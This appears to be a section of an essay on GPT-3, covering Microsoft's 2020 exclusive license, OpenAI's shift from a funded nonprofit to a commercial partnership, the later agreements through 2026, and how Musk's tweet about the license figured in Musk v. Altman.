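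If GPT-3's mistakes were evidence against understanding, the fact that newer models no longer make most of them is evidence for it, and the critics' position is much weaker than it was in 2020. The critics can still rely on the argument from training alone, but then the grape juice and the sawn door were never really evidence, and no future test could count against their view. Marcus and Davis did suggest a testable standard, that an intelligent agent would use what it knew about the ingredients to infer whether the mixture was safe. Current models usually meet that standard for text questions of this kind. Someone who still denies that they understand must mean something more by the word, such as conscious experience or direct contact with the physical world, which these tests did not measure.

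## Microsoft's exclusive license and OpenAI's mission

On September 22, 2020, while critics argued over what GPT-3 understood, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an exclusive license that let Microsoft build products with the model. MIT Technology Review treated the license as proof that OpenAI had given up its independence. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, made a similar complaint on Twitter. Microsoft's lawyers used his tweet against him in court in 2026.

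### What Microsoft received and API customers did not

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote the company's announcement and put the word "exclusively" in its headline. He also wrote that the deal would expand Microsoft's AI platform in a way that "democratizes AI technology", and that he wanted the platform to be available to everyone, including researchers and hobbyists.

OpenAI's own announcement did not say that the license was exclusive. It said OpenAI had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's products and services, and that the deal had "no impact on continued access" through the API. Both companies were telling the truth, because OpenAI's customers kept the access they had and no other outside company could get what Microsoft got.

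Neither post explained what the license covered. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model* reports that when a reporter asked for details, a Microsoft spokesperson said the license gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", so that Microsoft could build the model's abilities directly into its products. The article adds that the price was secret and that Microsoft did not immediately reply when asked which areas were exclusive.

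"Code" is imprecise here. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and OpenAI had already described GPT-3's design in its paper. The weights are the expensive part, because anyone without them would have to repeat a training run that cost millions of dollars. Microsoft could hardly have put GPT-3 in its own products without the weights, so the license almost certainly included them, though the spokesperson did not mention them.

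OpenAI's API customers could write prompts and fine-tune the model on their own examples. But they couldn't copy the model, change it in ways OpenAI didn't offer, or keep using a version that OpenAI had withdrawn.

A company that made customer-service software could use the API to train GPT-3 to answer in a particular tone. To run the model on its own computers and keep its clients' messages in-house, it would need the weights. Microsoft could run the model this way, but no other company could buy the right to do so.

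Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub later worked with OpenAI on Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3. According to *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, Microsoft also started offering its cloud customers direct access to GPT-3. So the "products and services" in OpenAI's announcement came to include access to the model itself, which OpenAI was also selling.

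### The magazine's case against the deal

*OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* ran under a subheading which complained that OpenAI was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". The argument has five steps:

1. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and raised its first billion dollars by promising to pursue AI for humanity's benefit, free of financial incentives.
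2. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm.
3. In July of that year it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.
4. Over the following months, Sam Altman began telling staff that OpenAI had to commercialize its technology to keep supporting its work.
5. Advanced AI needs so much computing that increasingly only the richest companies can afford it, which gives them power over both the research and the resulting products. OpenAI had seemed to offer an alternative that relied on neither corporate nor government money, and it no longer did.

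The magazine described the founding promise fairly. In December 2015 OpenAI (2015) wrote that it would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. It never promised to release every model, and it expected to work with companies. Selling access through an API therefore doesn't clearly breach the promise, but an exclusive license is harder to reconcile with the aim of distributing AI "evenly".

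The magazine was wrong about the first billion. OpenAI's 2015 post said that its backers "have committed $1 billion", but this was a pledge, and OpenAI later reported receiving much less. OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million. It also listed computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Google Cloud and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. These add up to about $239 million.

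This error makes OpenAI look worse than it should, because a lab that already had a donated billion dollars would have had much less reason to sell an exclusive license. The magazine also called Microsoft's money OpenAI's "second billion-dollar investment", when it was the first. The magazine reported that the investment was a mixture of cash and Azure credits, while Fortune (2019) described it as cash, some of which might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. Either way, Microsoft could expect OpenAI to spend part of the billion on using Microsoft's computers.

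The magazine's account of the for-profit arm left out two safeguards that OpenAI (2019) had announced in March of that year. The nonprofit's board would control the new company, and investors' returns would be capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Such a high cap would only matter if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which its founders were planning for.

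OpenAI's own posts are better evidence of its transformation than Altman's messages to staff. In March 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

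Four months later, when announcing Microsoft's investment, OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product would mean "changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its "preferred partner". OpenAI dropped that plan within 18 months, launching a product in June 2020 and granting Microsoft the exclusive license in September.

The license should not have surprised anyone who had read the July 2019 post, but its exclusivity was new. The post had called Microsoft a preferred partner, which still left room for competitors. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told Fortune that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

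### Could donations have paid for the mission?

OpenAI's main defense is that its mission cost far more than donors would give. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, about 40 times the donations listed above. It later wrote that it built its first product because, by 2020, it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before investors would provide more capital. This confirms the fourth step of the magazine's argument, although OpenAI presents it as serving the mission.

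Older emails suggest that OpenAI's need for money was real and not a later excuse. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and Brockman that they might be able to build AGI with less than $10 billion in hardware. In December 2018 Musk told them that even several hundred million dollars would be too little. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote. OpenAI (2024) chose which emails to publish, and did so while Musk was suing it, but Musk had no reason in 2018 to exaggerate the costs for OpenAI's benefit.

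OpenAI's need for money explains why it sold a license, but not why the license was exclusive, since it could have licensed GPT-3 to several companies. Microsoft may have paid more for exclusivity, and keeping the weights with one outside company probably made misuse easier to prevent. But without knowing the price, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's mission gained in return for excluding everyone else.

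GeekWire asked several experts in Seattle for their views the week of the announcement, and they were divided. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said OpenAI "should be renamed ClosedAI" and was effectively a for-profit company. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought OpenAI was still working to benefit humanity. He said it had to become more commercial to compete with corporate labs, and he didn't hold that against it.

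Domingos's point and the magazine's fifth step both start from the cost of computing. If only rich companies can afford it, a lab must either give up some independence to a rich partner or fall behind. That cost was also one of OpenAI's reasons for offering an API, but it doesn't justify withholding the weights from other companies that could afford to run the model.

OpenAI already depended on Microsoft before the license. Microsoft had become its exclusive cloud provider in July 2019 and had built the supercomputer that trained GPT-3. If OpenAI had refused the license, it would still have needed Microsoft's machines for its next model.

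OpenAI had taken corporate money from the start. Amazon Web Services and the technology company Infosys were among its founding backers, and credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up at least 43 percent of the donations OpenAI later listed. OpenAI was never fully the independent alternative that the magazine thought it had stopped being, though three competing donors had less hold over it than one supplier with an exclusive contract.

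### The agreements after GPT-3

The magazine predicted that OpenAI would exclusively license more models to Microsoft and that GPT-3 was "only the first". The companies' later agreements bear this out:

| Date | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Preferred partner for commercializing technology short of AGI |
| September 2020 | Exclusive license to GPT-3 |
| October 2025 | Exclusive rights until AGI, with access to models and products through 2032 |
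| April 2026 | Non-exclusive license to models and products through 2032 |

When OpenAI (2025) announced the October 2025 agreement, it wrote that Microsoft "continues to have exclusive IP rights", meaning rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. So the exclusivity had spread well beyond GPT-3 before that date. The magazine's prediction was, if anything, too modest, because it expected further licenses for individual models and Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's models and products in general. The 2025 agreement excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware and set an earlier end date for access to its confidential research methods. It also required an independent panel to verify the claim if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI.

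Microsoft's license became non-exclusive on April 27, 2026, five years and seven months after the GPT-3 announcement, leaving OpenAI free to sell all its products through any cloud provider (OpenAI, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that, in return, Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resold. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap.

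Microsoft still profits from OpenAI. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI generated $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter ending September 30, 2026. That was about 11 percent of the total, and more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

Whether OpenAI is "simply" benefiting Microsoft depends partly on the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

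The final arrangement of October 2025 left the nonprofit with more power than that. It kept control of the company's board and gained a veto over new model releases through agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth $130 billion. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent was worth about $135 billion.

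On paper, then, the nonprofit gained almost as much as Microsoft. But the restructuring also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so Microsoft can now keep profits that would once have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit had also done little for years. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings cited by Fortune (2026). Much of that drop probably came from most of OpenAI's staff moving to the for-profit arm, where the research continued.

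### The license in Musk v. Altman

On September 24, 2020, Musk replied to a Twitter thread about the license. *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3* quotes him calling the deal "the opposite of open" and writing that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

Musk, who had donated an estimated $38 million to $44 million to OpenAI, first sued it in 2024. By the time the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in 2026, he was accusing OpenAI and its leaders of breaching a charitable trust, which means using money given for a charitable purpose for something else. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, which means keeping gains they had no right to. His only claim against Microsoft was that it had knowingly helped with the breach.

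The tweet mattered because of the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. That deadline is counted from when the claimant knew or should have known of the harm. Russell Cohen, a lawyer for Microsoft, ended his closing argument by telling the jurors, "Just remember the tweet." In Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), his colleague Jay Jurata called those four words the whole limitations case.

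Cohen could use the tweet whether or not it was true. If Microsoft had captured OpenAI by 2020, Musk evidently knew it and could have sued then, and if it hadn't, that part of his complaint had no basis. The tweet is weaker evidence about anything Musk learned later, since a person can object to one deal and discover a more serious breach afterwards.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also testified about the license. Jurata asked him whether Musk had contacted him to object to the 2019 partnership, the 2020 license or a $10 billion investment in 2023. Nadella said no to each, and noted that he and Musk had each other's phone numbers, GeekWire reported from the trial.

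This testimony supported a separate defense, that Microsoft knew of no conditions on Musk's donations. It is only modest evidence because Musk had already objected to the deal in public. But his tweet didn't mention conditions, so Microsoft could have known he disliked the deal without knowing of any promise it might break.

On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, said the evidence on lateness largely overlapped with the evidence on the claims themselves, and that the jury had agreed with it. The evidence did overlap, since Musk had known for years that OpenAI needed billions, and in 2017 he had registered a for-profit company for it and sought majority ownership. But the jury ruled only on the timing, and a late claim fails whether or not it is true, so the verdict left open whether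 OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

The trial did produce evidence on the larger question, some favoring OpenAI and some favoring Musk. William Savitt, who also represented OpenAI, said that Musk was the only witness to testify that Altman and Brockman had made him false promises about the company's structure. But Nadella acknowledged under cross-examination that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, nor of any grants, research or open-sourced technology it had produced.

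Musk's lawyer also presented an internal Microsoft memo from January 2023 that projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested in OpenAI. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

Musk said he would appeal. By May 22 he had asked for permission to do so before the court dealt with the rest of the case, and OpenAI had opposed the request. The remaining disputes included antitrust claims against OpenAI by Musk and his company xAI, and OpenAI's counterclaims against them.
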